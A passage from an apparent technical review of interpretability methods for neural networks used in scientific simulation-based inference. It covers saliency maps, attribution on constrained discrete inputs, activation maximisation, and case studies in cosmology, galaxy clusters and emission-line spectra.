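Some information survives the mixing. Gradients are linear, so half the sum of (3, −3, 7) and (−1, 5, −5) gives back (1, 1, 1), and anyone who knows the right combination can unmix the maps without retraining. It is more useful to find the small changes to the data that leave all the summaries unaffected. Moving the data along (5, −2, −3) changes neither Σx nor Σx² to first order, so it changes neither mixture. The set of such directions is the same for every invertible recoding of the summary, and it shows which changes in the data have no first-order effect on any part of the summary. For a large image, though, this set is very large, and somebody would have to interpret it.

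### Explaining the parameter estimate instead

Another way to avoid arbitrary coordinates is to explain an output that has a fixed meaning. Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025), in *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, trained a network to output the posterior mean and variance of six parameters from maps of matter density. They then applied saliency maps, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP to the network's estimates of two parameters, the density of matter and the strength of its clumping. The posterior mean depends only on the simulator, the prior and the data, so any two well-trained networks should agree on it and, ideally, on its explanation. If the posterior comes from a normalising flow, one can estimate the mean by passing a fixed set of Gaussian draws through the flow and averaging the results, and then differentiate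 that average.

In the Gaussian example, the variance can be given an inverse-gamma prior with mean 1, chosen so that the posterior mean after three measurements is (2 + s)/5. For x = (1, −2, 3) this is 3.2, and its gradient is (0.4, −0.8, 1.2), one fifth of the gradient of s. Datasets simulated from the prior are a natural set of baselines, because the posterior mean averaged over them equals the prior mean. GradientSHAP attributions therefore add up to the amount by which this dataset moved the estimate away from the prior mean, which is easier to interpret than the change from the estimate for an arbitrary blank input. Here the attributions are (0, 0.6, 1.6), which sum to 3.2 − 1 = 2.2.

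Fixing the meaning of the output has drawbacks. An explanation of the estimate depends on the prior as well as the data. It also combines everything that bears on a parameter into one map. For example, if a network infers a mutation rate from both the number of variable sites and the frequencies of the variants, a map of the estimate superimposes the two, whereas separate summaries might have kept them apart. For retrieval, parameter confounding is worst when the output is an estimate, because the top examples over the whole prior are almost by definition datasets with extreme parameter values.

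Classifiers that compare models offer a similar choice of target, between the raw score of a class and its probability. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score, because a search can raise the probability by lowering the scores of the competing classes. They found the images from the probability less clear. *Feature Visualization* reports the same, but suggests that the probability may simply be harder to optimise. Nguyen and colleagues see a reason to prefer the probability, because it favours features that belong to one class and not to its neighbours. The probability is the more relevant target for scientists who want to know what distinguishes one cosmological model from its rivals, but the resulting image may show evidence against the rivals and nothing characteristic of the model itself.

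A posterior mean can also miss information in the data. In Hoffmann and Onnela's symmetric benchmark, the mean is zero for every dataset, so a perfect estimator would have zero gradient and zero attributions everywhere, even though the data are informative. The log ratio of the posterior density at two parameter values, log q(θ₁ | s(x)) − log q(θ₂ | s(x)), is a target that works in this case. It measures how strongly the data favour one value over the other, and it doesn't depend on how the network encodes its summary. For the variance of zero-mean Gaussian data, the exact log ratio is a constant plus (s/2)(1/σ₂² − 1/σ₁²), so its saliency map is again a rescaled copy of the data. The researcher has to choose which two values to compare, and different pairs may bring out different features.

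## Inputs that must obey structural rules

A gradient measures how the output changes when each entry of the input moves slightly up or down. This suits a list of Gaussian measurements, because any list of real numbers is a possible dataset. But the entries of a haplotype matrix can only be 0 or 1, and many matrices of zeros and ones could never come from a simulator. Evolutionary trees, graphs and particle collisions have their own rules. Gradient ascent on such data usually ends at an input that breaks the rules, and a saliency map may describe changes that no dataset could undergo.

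### Four chromosomes and two sites

A haplotype matrix with 4 chromosomes and 2 sites has 8 binary entries, which allows 2⁸ = 256 tables. By definition, the sample varies at every site, so no column can be all zeros or all ones. That leaves 14 of the 16 possible patterns for each column, and 14² = 196 valid tables.

Some simulators impose a further rule on pairs of columns. Suppose each site mutates only once and there is no recombination. All the chromosomes descend from an ancestor with the original version at both sites, written 00. The earlier mutation creates, say, 10. The later mutation happens either on a 00 chromosome, which creates 01, or on a 10 chromosome, which creates 11. Because it happens only once, no sample contains all four combinations. Geneticists call this the four-gamete rule. A table with four rows breaks it only if the rows are 00, 01, 10 and 11 in some order. These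 rows can be ordered in 24 ways, so 172 of the 196 tables obey the rule.

If 0 reliably marks the original version, the same argument excludes more tables. The ancestor was 00 whether or not the sample includes a 00 chromosome, so 01, 10 and 11 can't appear together, and only 136 tables remain. With recombination, all four combinations can occur and the count goes back to 196, so whether an input is valid depends on the simulator.

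The share of valid tables, 172 in 256 in the small case, shrinks quickly as tables grow. With 20 chromosomes and 10 sites, fewer than one random binary table in a billion passes the four-gamete rule for every pair of columns. Gradient ascent also moves through a continuous space in which binary tables are isolated points. Even a small step from a valid table produces entries such as 0.03, which were absent from the network's training data.

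### What rounding can break

The obvious repair is to let the entries vary between 0 and 1 during the search and round them at the end. A simple statistic shows how this can fail. Count the differences between every pair of chromosomes and add them up. A column with k ones contributes k(4 − k), so the total is

s = k₁(4 − k₁) + k₂(4 − k₂)

The highest value is 8, reached when each column has two ones. For fractional tables, k is the column's sum. The gradient is then 4 − 2k for every entry in the column, so ascent shifts all four entries equally until they sum to 2.

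If every entry starts at 0.1, every entry ends at 0.5. This table scores 8, but rounding makes the entries all 0 or all 1, so the columns no longer vary and the score drops to 0. Any network that ignores the order of the chromosomes, as it should, has this problem when all entries start at the same value, because identical rows have identical gradients and ascent can never make them differ.

Starting from noise avoids the tie, but the result can still break the structural rules. Ascent might end with the columns (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.7, 0.4), which also score 8. They round to (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), which still score 8, but the rows are now 11, 10, 01 and 00, a combination the four-gamete rule forbids. Most binary tables that score 8 (24 of 36) break this rule. Rounding can also lower the score of a table that stays valid. For example, a column of (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4)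 contributes 4 before rounding and 3 afterwards.

### Directions in which no dataset can move

Saliency maps can have these problems too, even though they start from a valid dataset. The gradient depends on how the network behaves at inputs very close to that dataset, where there is no training data.

Adding c·x(1 − x) to a trained summary s, where x is one entry of a binary table, doesn't change the summary's value on any binary table, because the added term is zero at both 0 and 1. The training loss, test loss and posteriors also stay the same. But the derivative with respect to x rises by c if the entry is 0 and falls by c if it is 1. Choosing a separate c for each entry could give a dataset any saliency map. The data therefore do not determine the gradient, which depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the training algorithm.

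Integrated gradients has a milder form of the same problem. Even when the dataset and the baseline are both binary, the path between them passes through non-binary values. For a dataset with ones in both entries and a baseline of zeros, adding c·x₁(1 − x₁)·x₂, which is also zero on every binary table, lowers the first entry's attribution by c/6 and raises the second's by the same amount. The sum doesn't change, so checking completeness would not reveal the difference.

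Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space. For any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface, but whose gradient map matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D. Both maps are scaled so that no entry exceeds one half in size. Photographs probably lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, so the bound is small. Binary tables are the extreme case, with d = 0.

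In the simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can add 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score without changing any applicant's score, because the added term is always zero. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, so an explanation based on gradients suggests that gender hardly matters.

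Anders and colleagues also retrained image classifiers so that their explanations would show the number 42. The resulting maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single retrained network produced the false image under plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients. The experiment shows that good predictions do not guarantee meaningful gradients, but because these networks were deliberately trained to mislead, it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary network's gradient is arbitrary.

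### Removing the components that break a rule

Work on DNA gives an estimate. Networks usually receive a DNA sequence in one-hot form: each position has four numbers, one per base, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The four numbers always add up to 1, so no real sequence can raise all of them together. In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) remove this component from the gradient. The direction that breaks the sum rule is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), and subtracting the part of the gradient G that lies along it gives

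G − (G · n)n = G − mean(G)

The correction subtracts the average of the four gradients at each position from each of them. For example, (5, 4, 4, 3) becomes (1, 0, 0, −1). The original gradients make the position seem very important whichever base it holds, but the corrected map shows only a modest preference for the first base over the last.

The angle between the gradient and the plane of valid sums measures the size of the forbidden component. In this example it is about 80°. For a network trained on synthetic sequences, Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 60° at about 5–15% of positions, above 45° at 10–20% and above 30° at 20–40%. Networks trained on real protein-binding data gave similar figures. Most angles were close to zero, so the gradients of ordinary networks are far from entirely arbitrary. Larger initial weights produced larger angles, as one would expect if training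 leaves part of the initial randomness in place.

The synthetic sequences contained planted patterns, so the team could check each map against them. Across 50 training runs per network, the correction consistently improved saliency maps and also improved integrated gradients and two other methods. The team recommends always applying it, but warns that it does not remove other sources of noise.

Real sequences occupy only the corners of the permitted region, but the corrected gradient still describes moves towards mixtures, such as a position that is 90% A and 10% C. The correction doesn't help with a haplotype matrix, because each entry is a single number with no sum rule to enforce. There is nothing to subtract, so the x(1 − x) problem remains.

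For discrete data, it is safer to make an actual change to the input and rerun the network. Geneticists call this in silico mutagenesis when they replace one base at a time. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that it needs no correction because every input is a possible sequence. In a haplotype matrix, however, a single change can break a rule. Flipping the only 1 in a column leaves a site that doesn't vary, and shuffling haplotypes can create forbidden combinations.

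Where the rules have no simple formula, Anders and colleagues estimate the permitted directions from data. They either fit a flat surface through an input's nearest neighbours in a dataset or train an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it), then project the gradient onto the directions they find. The projected maps of their original and manipulated networks looked much alike. For one set of small colour photographs, the autoencoder version took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. A differentiable simulator would make the estimate unnecessary, because the derivatives of its output with respect to its parameters and random draws give the directions in which the data can move.

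### Rules for trees, graphs, collisions and fields

A short program can check whether an input obeys the hard rules, which have no exceptions. Statistical regularities hold for most simulated datasets but not all, so an input can only be more or less typical. For example, in the standard model of a neutral population of constant size, about 27% of the variable sites in a sample of four chromosomes have exactly two copies of the mutation. A matrix with a hundred variable sites that all have two copies can satisfy every hard rule, but the simulator would almost never produce it.

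| Data | Hard rules | Statistical regularities |
|---|---|---|
| Haplotype matrix | Entries are 0 or 1; every column varies; four-gamete rule in some simulators | Rare variants outnumber common ones; nearby columns are correlated |
| Tree as a vector | No negative branch lengths; fixed order of tips; fixed average branch length | How balanced the tree is; when most branching happens |
| Graph | Entries are 0 or 1; symmetric matrix if edges have no direction; sometimes a limit on edges per node | Density, clustering, spread of connections |
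| Particle collision | Conservation of energy, momentum and charge; a fixed relation between each particle's energy, momentum and mass | Number of particles; typical energies and angles |
| Physical field | No negative densities; zero divergence for magnetic fields | Power spectrum; clusters, filaments and voids |

A vector can conceal a lot of structure, as it does when it encodes a tree. In *Deep learning from phylogenies to uncover the epidemiological dynamics of outbreaks*, Voznica, Zhukova and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate quantities such as the infectious period from the family tree of a pathogen's samples. To turn a tree into a vector, they arranged each branching point so that the side with the most recent sample was on the left, then visited the branching points and tips from left to right. They recorded each branching point's distance from the root and each tip's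 distance from the branching point visited just before it. The first entry is the height of the tree. They rescaled each tree so that its average branch length was 1, and added zeros to make all vectors the same length.

For example, a tree might have three tips, A, B and C, at distances 2, 1.6 and 1.2 from the root, with A and B splitting at distance 0.8. Without the added zeros, its vector is (2, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 1.2). Raising the second entry above 2 would place the split after A and give A's branch a negative length. Raising the third entry above 1.2 would make B more recent than A, so the encoding would have to list B first. The fourth entry is the root's distance from itself and must be zero.

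Raising only the last entry breaks the rule about average length. The tip entries always add up to the total branch length, here 2 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 4, which must equal the number of branches. This is a sum rule like the one for DNA, and the same correction works if the average gradient of the tip entries is subtracted from each tip entry's gradient. The other rules on lengths and order are inequalities, so they don't restrict small changes until an entry reaches its limit.

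For graphs, the usual input is an adjacency matrix, in which a 1 marks an edge between two nodes. Renumbering the nodes rearranges the matrix but leaves the graph the same, so *From Mice to Trains* (Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) uses summary networks whose output doesn't depend on the numbering. As with haplotypes, if every edge starts at the same value and the nodes have no distinguishing features, every edge then gets the same gradient, and ascent can only make the whole graph denser or sparser.

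Rules can also link one time step to the next. In *Calibrating Agent-based Models to Microdata with Graph Neural Networks*, Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) study a simulated society of 20 people. Opinions are −1 or 1, and the tie between two people lies between −1 and 1. At each step, the new tie is (1 − λ) times the old tie plus λ times their average agreement, where λ is a parameter to infer. The 190 pairs and 25 steps give 4,750 equations that must hold for the same λ. Gradient ascent constrained only to keep every tie in range would almost certainly generate a history that no value of λ could produce.

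In a particle collision, each particle's energy, momentum and mass must satisfy E² = p² + m² (in units where the speed of light is 1), and the momenta perpendicular to the beam must cancel. Particle physicists have tried gradient ascent on collision events, where changing one particle's momentum requires adjusting its energy and the other particles. The perpendicular momenta cancel exactly in the collision itself but not in the recorded event, because detectors miss neutrinos and measure everything else imperfectly.

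Convergence maps have fewer hard rules. If the processing subtracts the mean or filters out fine detail, every valid map has zero mean or lacks fine detail, respectively, and one can remove the forbidden components exactly. Otherwise, almost any pixel values are possible above a lower limit set by completely empty lines of sight. The properties that make a map look like the sky are mostly statistical, so an unrealistic map is harder to detect than an invalid haplotype matrix.

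### Relaxing the rules during the search

One can project the input onto the nearest valid input after each ascent step. This works well for rules that fix a sum but badly for binary data. If a step moves an entry from 0 to 0.03, projection returns it to 0 and the search makes no progress. Researchers who study graphs therefore tend to allow fractional entries and make them behave as much like binary ones as possible.

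Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, give each possible edge a probability and run gradient ascent on the probabilities. To draw a nearly binary edge in a way that has a gradient, they use

a = sigmoid((ω + log ε − log(1 − ε)) / τ)

where ω is the log odds of the edge, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. With ω = 0 and ε = 0.7, a temperature of 1 gives a = 0.7, and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.9998. The second value is almost a real edge, but the gradient with respect to ω is about a hundred times smaller. The method also treats edges as independent, so the probabilities can't express a rule that links several edges, such as a limit on the number of bonds an atom may form.

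Wang and Shen keep the graph realistic by adding a reward for similarity to the average graph of the target class, measured in the network's internal representation. They tested this on a classifier that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. Without the reward, the search reached a much higher score, but the graph lacked the NO₂ groups characteristic of mutagenic molecules.

Similarity of this kind does not guarantee validity. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two meaningless graphs for the same task, one with nearly every possible edge and one close to a simple chain. The classifier assigned both to the target class with nearly 100% probability, and both had a similarity above 0.9. Yue and colleagues reject such graphs by requiring the number of edges per node to lie within three standard deviations of the class average, here between about 0.99 and 1.25. A graph could pass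 this statistical test and still contain an atom with too many bonds.

Fractional edges cause a further problem if the network has only received binary graphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats them as off-distribution inputs and trains a substitute network on graphs with weighted edges. The explanation then describes the substitute, which may differ from the original.

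A graph that looks wrong can still be informative, however. Wang and Shen's search on a classifier with 99.6% accuracy produced an imperfect version of a shape called House-X. They guessed that the classifier was using a looser rule than the true one, built eight other shapes that satisfied the looser rule, and attached each to 5,000 graphs. The classifier mistook between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 for House-X, depending on the shape, so the imperfect version was an accurate description of the network.

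### Searching among discrete inputs

A search can also avoid fractional values. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network by reinforcement learning to build a graph one edge at a time. The network receives a reward when the class probability rises and a penalty when the graph breaks a rule, for example when an atom has more bonds than its valency allows. If the total reward for a step is negative, the program undoes the step.

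On the mutation task, XGNN found carbon rings and NO₂ groups, which chemists associate with mutagenic molecules. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs may not be real compounds, because valency is the only chemical rule they included. The search is also slow. In Wang and Shen's comparison, it took 128 seconds per class, while their own method took 12. Trying every possibility is feasible only for tiny inputs. A rooted tree with 10 labelled tips can have more than 34 million branching patterns, ignoring branch lengths.

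Yu and Gao (2024) measured how often the generated molecules were chemically valid. On one dataset of mutagenic compounds, 29.5% of XGNN's molecules and 16% of GNNInterpreter's were valid. On a second dataset, the figures were 45% and 7%. Penalties and similarity rewards evidently discourage invalid molecules without excluding them. Yu and Gao's method, MAGE, assembles molecules from rings and other fragments found in real compounds, and all of its molecules were valid. However, it can only combine known fragments, so it could miss a classifier's response to a structure that those fragments can't form.

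### Searching inside a trained generator

If no one can write down the rules, a generator network can learn them approximately from examples. The search changes the generator's input code z instead of the data. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) maximised a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖, where G turns a code into an image and a is the unit's value. They also kept each element of the code within the range found for real images. The pictures were much more lifelike than earlier ones, but their quality fell when the network under study had a different architecture from the one used to train the generator. The generator and the unit both influence the picture, so a realistic result doesn't prove that the unit depends on all the realistic detail.

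Generators can also produce unrealistic data when the search pushes them too far. In *GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) studied a network that detects singing in short audio clips, and tried 27 combinations of settings. The worst produced clips with peak energies ten times those of real recordings, and network outputs as high as 78. To choose between settings automatically, they compared the mean and variance of the outputs with those for the 50 highest-scoring real clips.

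A scientist with a simulator could use the same check, with the highest-scoring simulations in place of real clips. This would make synthesising an input less useful, because the result could not be much more extreme than those simulations.

The usual penalty rewards codes with high probability density, which pulls the search towards a code of all zeros. Mishra and colleagues use this penalty with codes drawn from a 128-dimensional Gaussian, but random codes from that distribution are almost never close to zero. Their typical length is √128, or about 11.3, so holding the length near that value keeps the search closer to the codes the generator was trained on.

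Even good generators only approximate hard rules. In *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, Das and Heindorf (2025) explain GNNs without using gradients. They train generators on real graphs, discard any generated graph that connects the wrong types of node, and keep the remaining graph with the highest class probability. Discarding the invalid graphs takes little compute, but a simulator would not have produced them.

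### Searching the simulator's own inputs

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) writes a simulator as x = g(θ, ξ), where ξ is all its random draws. This suggests holding θ fixed and searching for the ξ that maximises s(g(θ, ξ)). Every candidate is an output of the simulator, so it obeys every hard rule, including rules nobody has written down.

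In the small haplotype example, ξ consists of a family tree for the four chromosomes and the branch on which each mutation happens. Suppose A and B are close relatives, as are C and D. The tree then has six branches, one above each chromosome and one above each of the pairs AB and CD. A mutation puts a 1 in every chromosome below its branch. There are 36 ways to place the two mutations, and every resulting table is valid. If both mutations start on the branch above A, the statistic s is 6. Moving them one at a time to the branch above AB raises s to 7 and then to 8. The search reaches the same maximum as the fractional ascent while using only valid tables.

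The main difficulty is that most simulators in genetics make discrete choices, such as which two lineages merge, so there is no gradient to follow and each trial needs another run. The programmer also has to make the random draws accessible. If the program takes them from a single stream, altering an early one may change the role of every later draw.

A valid output may also require extremely improbable draws. For Gaussian measurements xᵢ = σξᵢ, the sum of squares can grow without limit even when σ is fixed. The search therefore needs either a penalty for improbable ξ or a limit on how improbable ξ can be. If θ is also left free, the search will probably move to the edge of the prior and show only what extreme parameters look like.

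Retrieval also guarantees valid inputs and needs no access to the random draws, though its top scores rise slowly. One sensible option is to retrieve the best simulations and then improve them by slightly changing their random draws.

Real data may lie outside the simulator's range. *Phylogenetic Methods Meet Deep Learning* (Braichenko, Borges and Kosiol, 2025) describes classifiers that distinguished simulated from real DNA and protein alignments with 93.0–99.9% accuracy. A summary could therefore respond strongly to a feature that occurs in real sequences but never in simulated ones, and no method that stays within the simulator's range would find it. An unconstrained search might find it, but will also turn up many responses that don't matter in practice.

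### Could a misspecification detector flag invalid inputs?

Schmitt and colleagues designed a way to detect real data that the simulator can't reproduce. They train the summary network so that the summaries of simulated datasets follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. They then measure how far the summaries of real data lie from that distribution, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. They report that the method works on problems in cell biology, decision making and epidemics.

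The same detector would probably flag inputs produced by activation maximisation often, but for the wrong reason. This is an inference, since neither their work nor the graph research described above tests it. Activation maximisation deliberately pushes a summary to an extreme value, so the resulting input will look unusual in summary space whether or not it is valid. The detector would also flag a genuine simulation with an extreme summary.

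The detector could also miss invalid inputs with ordinary summaries. The table with 0.5 in every entry has a pairwise-difference score of 8, the same as a valid table with two ones in each column, so a detector that receives only the score cannot tell them apart. Yue and colleagues' meaningless graphs, with similarities above 0.9, are the closest available evidence and suggest that this happens in practice. However, their network was a classifier, and its internal representation was not trained to follow a known distribution.

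Adding the detector's distance to the search as a penalty would not solve the problem, since the search could lower the distance without making the input valid. For hard rules, checking the data directly is easier and more reliable. A detector may be more useful for convergence maps, where realism is mostly statistical, but it should examine the map itself or a separate set of statistics instead of the summary that the search is maximising. An easy test of either version would be to break one rule at a time in simulated datasets and count how many the detector flags.

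## Studies that synthesise or retrieve high-scoring inputs

Scientists have searched for high-scoring inputs to networks that analyse dark matter, galaxies, nebulae, particle collisions and brain recordings. These networks were all classifiers or point estimators, which output a single value for each parameter. None was a summary network trained jointly with a density estimator. Some teams also maximised unlabelled hidden units, which are the closest equivalent to learned summary statistics in these studies. The teams varied widely in how they checked their interpretations, and some did little more than inspect the high-scoring inputs by eye.

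### Pictures judged by eye

In *Estimating Cosmological Parameters from the Dark Matter Distribution*, Ravanbakhsh, Oliva and colleagues (2016) trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to estimate the density of matter and the strength of its clumping. They ran 500 simulations of dark matter and cut each into cubes of 64 × 64 × 64 cells. The network's estimates of the matter density had an average error of 2.8%, compared with 7.2% for a standard fit to the power spectrum. The two methods were about equally accurate for clumping.

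The team then maximised units in the first fully connected layer, which combines the outputs of the convolutional layers, while bounding the norm of the input. They published results for seven of the layer's 1,024 units. The maximising cubes contained repeating clumps, and the team suggested that the network had learned to use periodic concentrations of mass to predict the parameters.

This interpretation rests on the pictures alone, and a norm-bounded search can produce repeating patterns from a very simple statistic. Suppose that a unit measures the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency k and adds them up with fixed weights:

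s(x) = Σ w(k) |x̂(k)|²

Here x̂(k) is the amplitude of the wave with frequency k. Fixing the norm of x also fixes the sum of |x̂(k)|², so the score is highest when the input consists only of waves at the frequency with the largest weight. Maximising a unit that had learned only a weighted power spectrum could therefore also produce periodic clumps. The network's accuracy on the matter density suggests that it used more information than this, but the seven pictures don't show what that information was.

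The appearance of the pictures also influenced the choice of constraint. A bound on the norm allows negative densities, which no simulation contains. In a footnote, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every density positive and fixing the total seems more appropriate. They tried enforcing both conditions with a penalty, but the search "did not produce visually meaningful features". The penalty may just have made the search harder. Or the periodic patterns may have depended on negative densities, in which case they are weak evidence of how the network handles real simulations.

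In *Detecting gravitational lenses using machine learning*, Wilde, Serjeant and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that detect strong gravitational lenses, in which a massive galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into arcs or a complete ring. They trained the classifiers on simulated Euclid space telescope images in four colour bands. They named the two main networks OU-66 and OU-200 after the width of their input images in pixels.

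They generated an image for each class by running 5,000 steps of gradient ascent from random noise. They describe no penalty or bound. The "lens" image was a large blue ring around a mostly red area for OU-66, and a blob and a diagonal streak for OU-200. The "non-lens" image was a large blue and green blob for both networks.

Wilde and colleagues also used DeepDream, which Google researchers introduced in 2015 and which starts the ascent from an existing image instead of noise. They started from an image of a lens and maximised each classifier's "non-lens" output. With OU-200, the ring turned red. With OU-66, it broke into two straighter pieces that resembled edge-on spiral galaxies. They concluded that OU-200 relied more on colour and OU-66 more on shape, and warned that the classifiers might miss lenses whose background galaxy is red.

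That warning is plausible, since the training data contained no red arcs or rings and other groups have reported a similar bias. However, the team's detection rates don't clearly support it. They tested the networks on simulated compound lenses, which contain two sets of lensed images and tended to be redder than the training data. OU-200 detected 75% of the compound arcs and 56% of the double rings, but only 44% of the ordinary test lenses. The compound images also differed in other ways, such as lacking additional background galaxies, so these figures don't isolate the effect of colour. Changing only the ring's colour in otherwise identical simulations would be a much better test.

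For hidden units, the team placed the highest-scoring simulated image beside a synthesised one. The top image for one filter had its lens in the bottom right corner, and the synthesised image had a blue and green patch in the same place on a red background. Retrieval and synthesis both support the conclusion that the filter responds to blue features in that part of the image.

Visual inspection can also fail to reveal what a classifier has learned. When Wilde and colleagues rotated and flipped the non-lens images to balance the two classes, accuracy rose above 90%. The classifier had learned to recognise the orientation of the telescope's blur, which differed between the original and the rotated images. The team could not see this difference by eye, so they would probably not have recognised it in a synthesised image either.

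### Making a galaxy cluster look heavier

Astronomers can estimate a galaxy cluster's mass from the X-rays its hot gas emits. Ntampaka, Zuhone and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Galaxy Cluster X-ray Masses*, trained a point estimator for this task on 7,896 simulated images of 329 clusters. Its estimates had a scatter of about 12%, compared with 15–18% for a standard method based on total X-ray brightness outside the core.

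The team used a version of DeepDream to find which changes to a given cluster's image would raise the network's mass estimate. They computed the gradient of the estimated mass with respect to each pixel, added it to the image and repeated the step once. Because pixel values are photon counts, they set negative values to zero and rounded the rest to whole numbers. They report that these adjustments did not significantly affect the estimated masses or their conclusions. With only two steps, the total change is close to a saliency map of the mass estimate and gives little indication of what a maximising cluster would look like.

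The search typically added photons outside about 0.2 R500 (R500 is a standard measure of a cluster's radius) and left the core nearly unchanged. The team plotted the added photons as a fraction of those already there, which makes changes to a bright core look small, but maps of the number of added photons also showed a ring outside the core. This result fits existing practice, since astronomers often exclude the core because its brightness varies a lot between clusters of the same mass.

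In one cluster that did not fit the pattern, the search added photons close to the centre and left a region above and to the right of it unchanged. Ntampaka and colleagues found two very bright pixels in that region, probably caused by unphysical gas particles in the simulation. The network apparently treated these pixels as the core. This suggests that the network makes some use of the core, since a bright peak seems to determine which region it excludes. The image was a valid input, but it contained a feature that would not occur in a real cluster.

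In *Galaxy cluster mass estimation with deep learning and hydrodynamical simulations*, Yan, Mead and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with a different simulation and added a second test. They trained separate point estimators on images of stars, of X-rays in two energy ranges, and of the Compton y parameter, which measures how hot gas affects the cosmic microwave background. They ran one or two DeepDream steps, then covered small regions of the original image with a soft-edged mask and recorded how much the estimated mass changed.

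For X-rays, both tests indicated that the outskirts mattered more than the core. The correlation between the X-ray signal and the true mass was 0.58 in the core and 0.94 in the surrounding ring. Giving the core little weight would therefore be a good strategy, and the masks provide more direct evidence that the network did so.

The two tests agreed less well on the other images. In the Compton y images, the gradient traced two contours around the outskirts of massive clusters, whereas masking showed that the centre was important. In the star images, the gradient was strongest beside the galaxies, but masking the central galaxy greatly reduced the estimated mass. Both results can be correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in brightness, while a mask removes most of the signal from a region and leaves a hole that no training image contained. If Yan and colleagues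 had used only DeepDream, they might have concluded that the centre was unimportant in the Compton y images too.

### How noise changes the maximising spectrum

Spectra are easier to interpret than images because each emission line comes from a known element. Bracci, Belfiore and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying spectra of emission-line regions with neural networks*, trained classifiers on simulated spectra of four kinds of glowing gas: regions ionised by young stars, planetary nebulae (gas shed by dying stars), supernova remnants, and diffuse gas between nebulae. They maximised the output for each class at three noise levels. The classifier for noise-free spectra made no errors on test data. For noisy spectra, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.97 when the brightest hydrogen line was 100 times stronger than the noise and 0.82 when it was 20 times stronger.

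Without noise, the maximising spectra peaked most prominently at faint lines of nitrogen, sulphur, oxygen and helium. At the intermediate noise level, they combined faint and bright lines, and at the highest level the bright lines dominated. The team noted that the lines at the highest noise level resembled those astronomers already use. For example, the spectrum for planetary nebulae emphasised bright lines of oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, which form a standard test for these objects.

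This shift is expected given the noise levels. A line 5% as strong as the brightest hydrogen line is about five times as strong as the noise at the intermediate level, but only about equal to it at the highest level, where a classifier that still depended heavily on such lines would perform poorly. The team found that the classifier trained at the intermediate level scored only 0.56 on the noisiest spectra, compared with 0.82 for the one trained on them. This supports their interpretation, though a classifier can also fail on unfamiliar noise for other reasons.

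The heights of the peaks are harder to interpret. Bracci and colleagues take a more prominent peak, positive or negative, to mean greater influence on the classification. But gradient ascent depends on how much the score changes per unit of brightness, and faint lines vary much less than bright ones. For example, a linear score might give a faint line a weight of 10 and a bright line a weight of 0.5. If the faint line's strength varies by 0.01 between nebulae and the bright line's by 1, the faint line changes the score by 0.1 and the bright line by 0.5. Gradient ascent would still make the faint line's peak 20 times higher. How the peaks change between noise levels is therefore more informative than their relative heights in any one spectrum.

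The classifiers in that comparison also differed in size. The noise-free one had hidden layers of 16 and 4 units, while the other two had 128 and 64, which could partly explain its emphasis on faint lines. Without noise, many combinations of lines might also separate the classes perfectly, and another training run could produce a classifier that relies on a different combination. This makes it hard to accept the team's suggestion that these faint lines are the most suitable for classifying nebulae.

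The team also applied a classifier to more than two million real spectra from the galaxy M33. They had to leave out an oxygen line that was associated with supernova remnants in the maximising spectra, because light from the Earth's atmosphere contaminated it. The classifier then had difficulty telling supernova remnants from diffuse gas, as one would expect if the line was important. However, the earlier classifiers also confused these classes somewhat, and the team did not report a matched comparison with and without the line.

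Its other results agreed fairly well with traditional methods. The area classified as planetary nebulae had an overlap score of 0.69 with the area selected by a standard line ratio, where 1 means identical areas. The score for supernova remnants and diffuse gas together was 0.73. The two methods could still be using different lines, since several lines often rise and fall together.

### Can selection replace synthesis?

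Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, give two reasons for synthesising inputs instead of selecting the highest-scoring simulated ones. First, even a large dataset may contain too few high-scoring examples to show what they have in common. Second, and more important in their view, selected examples may share features that are merely correlated with those the classifier uses, an objection that *Feature Visualization* also raises.

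The classifiers separate simulated particle collisions that produce stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark, from others that mostly produce ordinary top quarks. The input is 19 variables that describe two leptons (electrons or muons), two jets (sprays of particles) and the missing momentum, which undetected particles carry away. These variables avoid some of the structural rules for collisions, because they include no separate energies that must be kept consistent with the momenta. But a few of the variables can only be 1 or −1 in a real event, and the search treats them as continuous.

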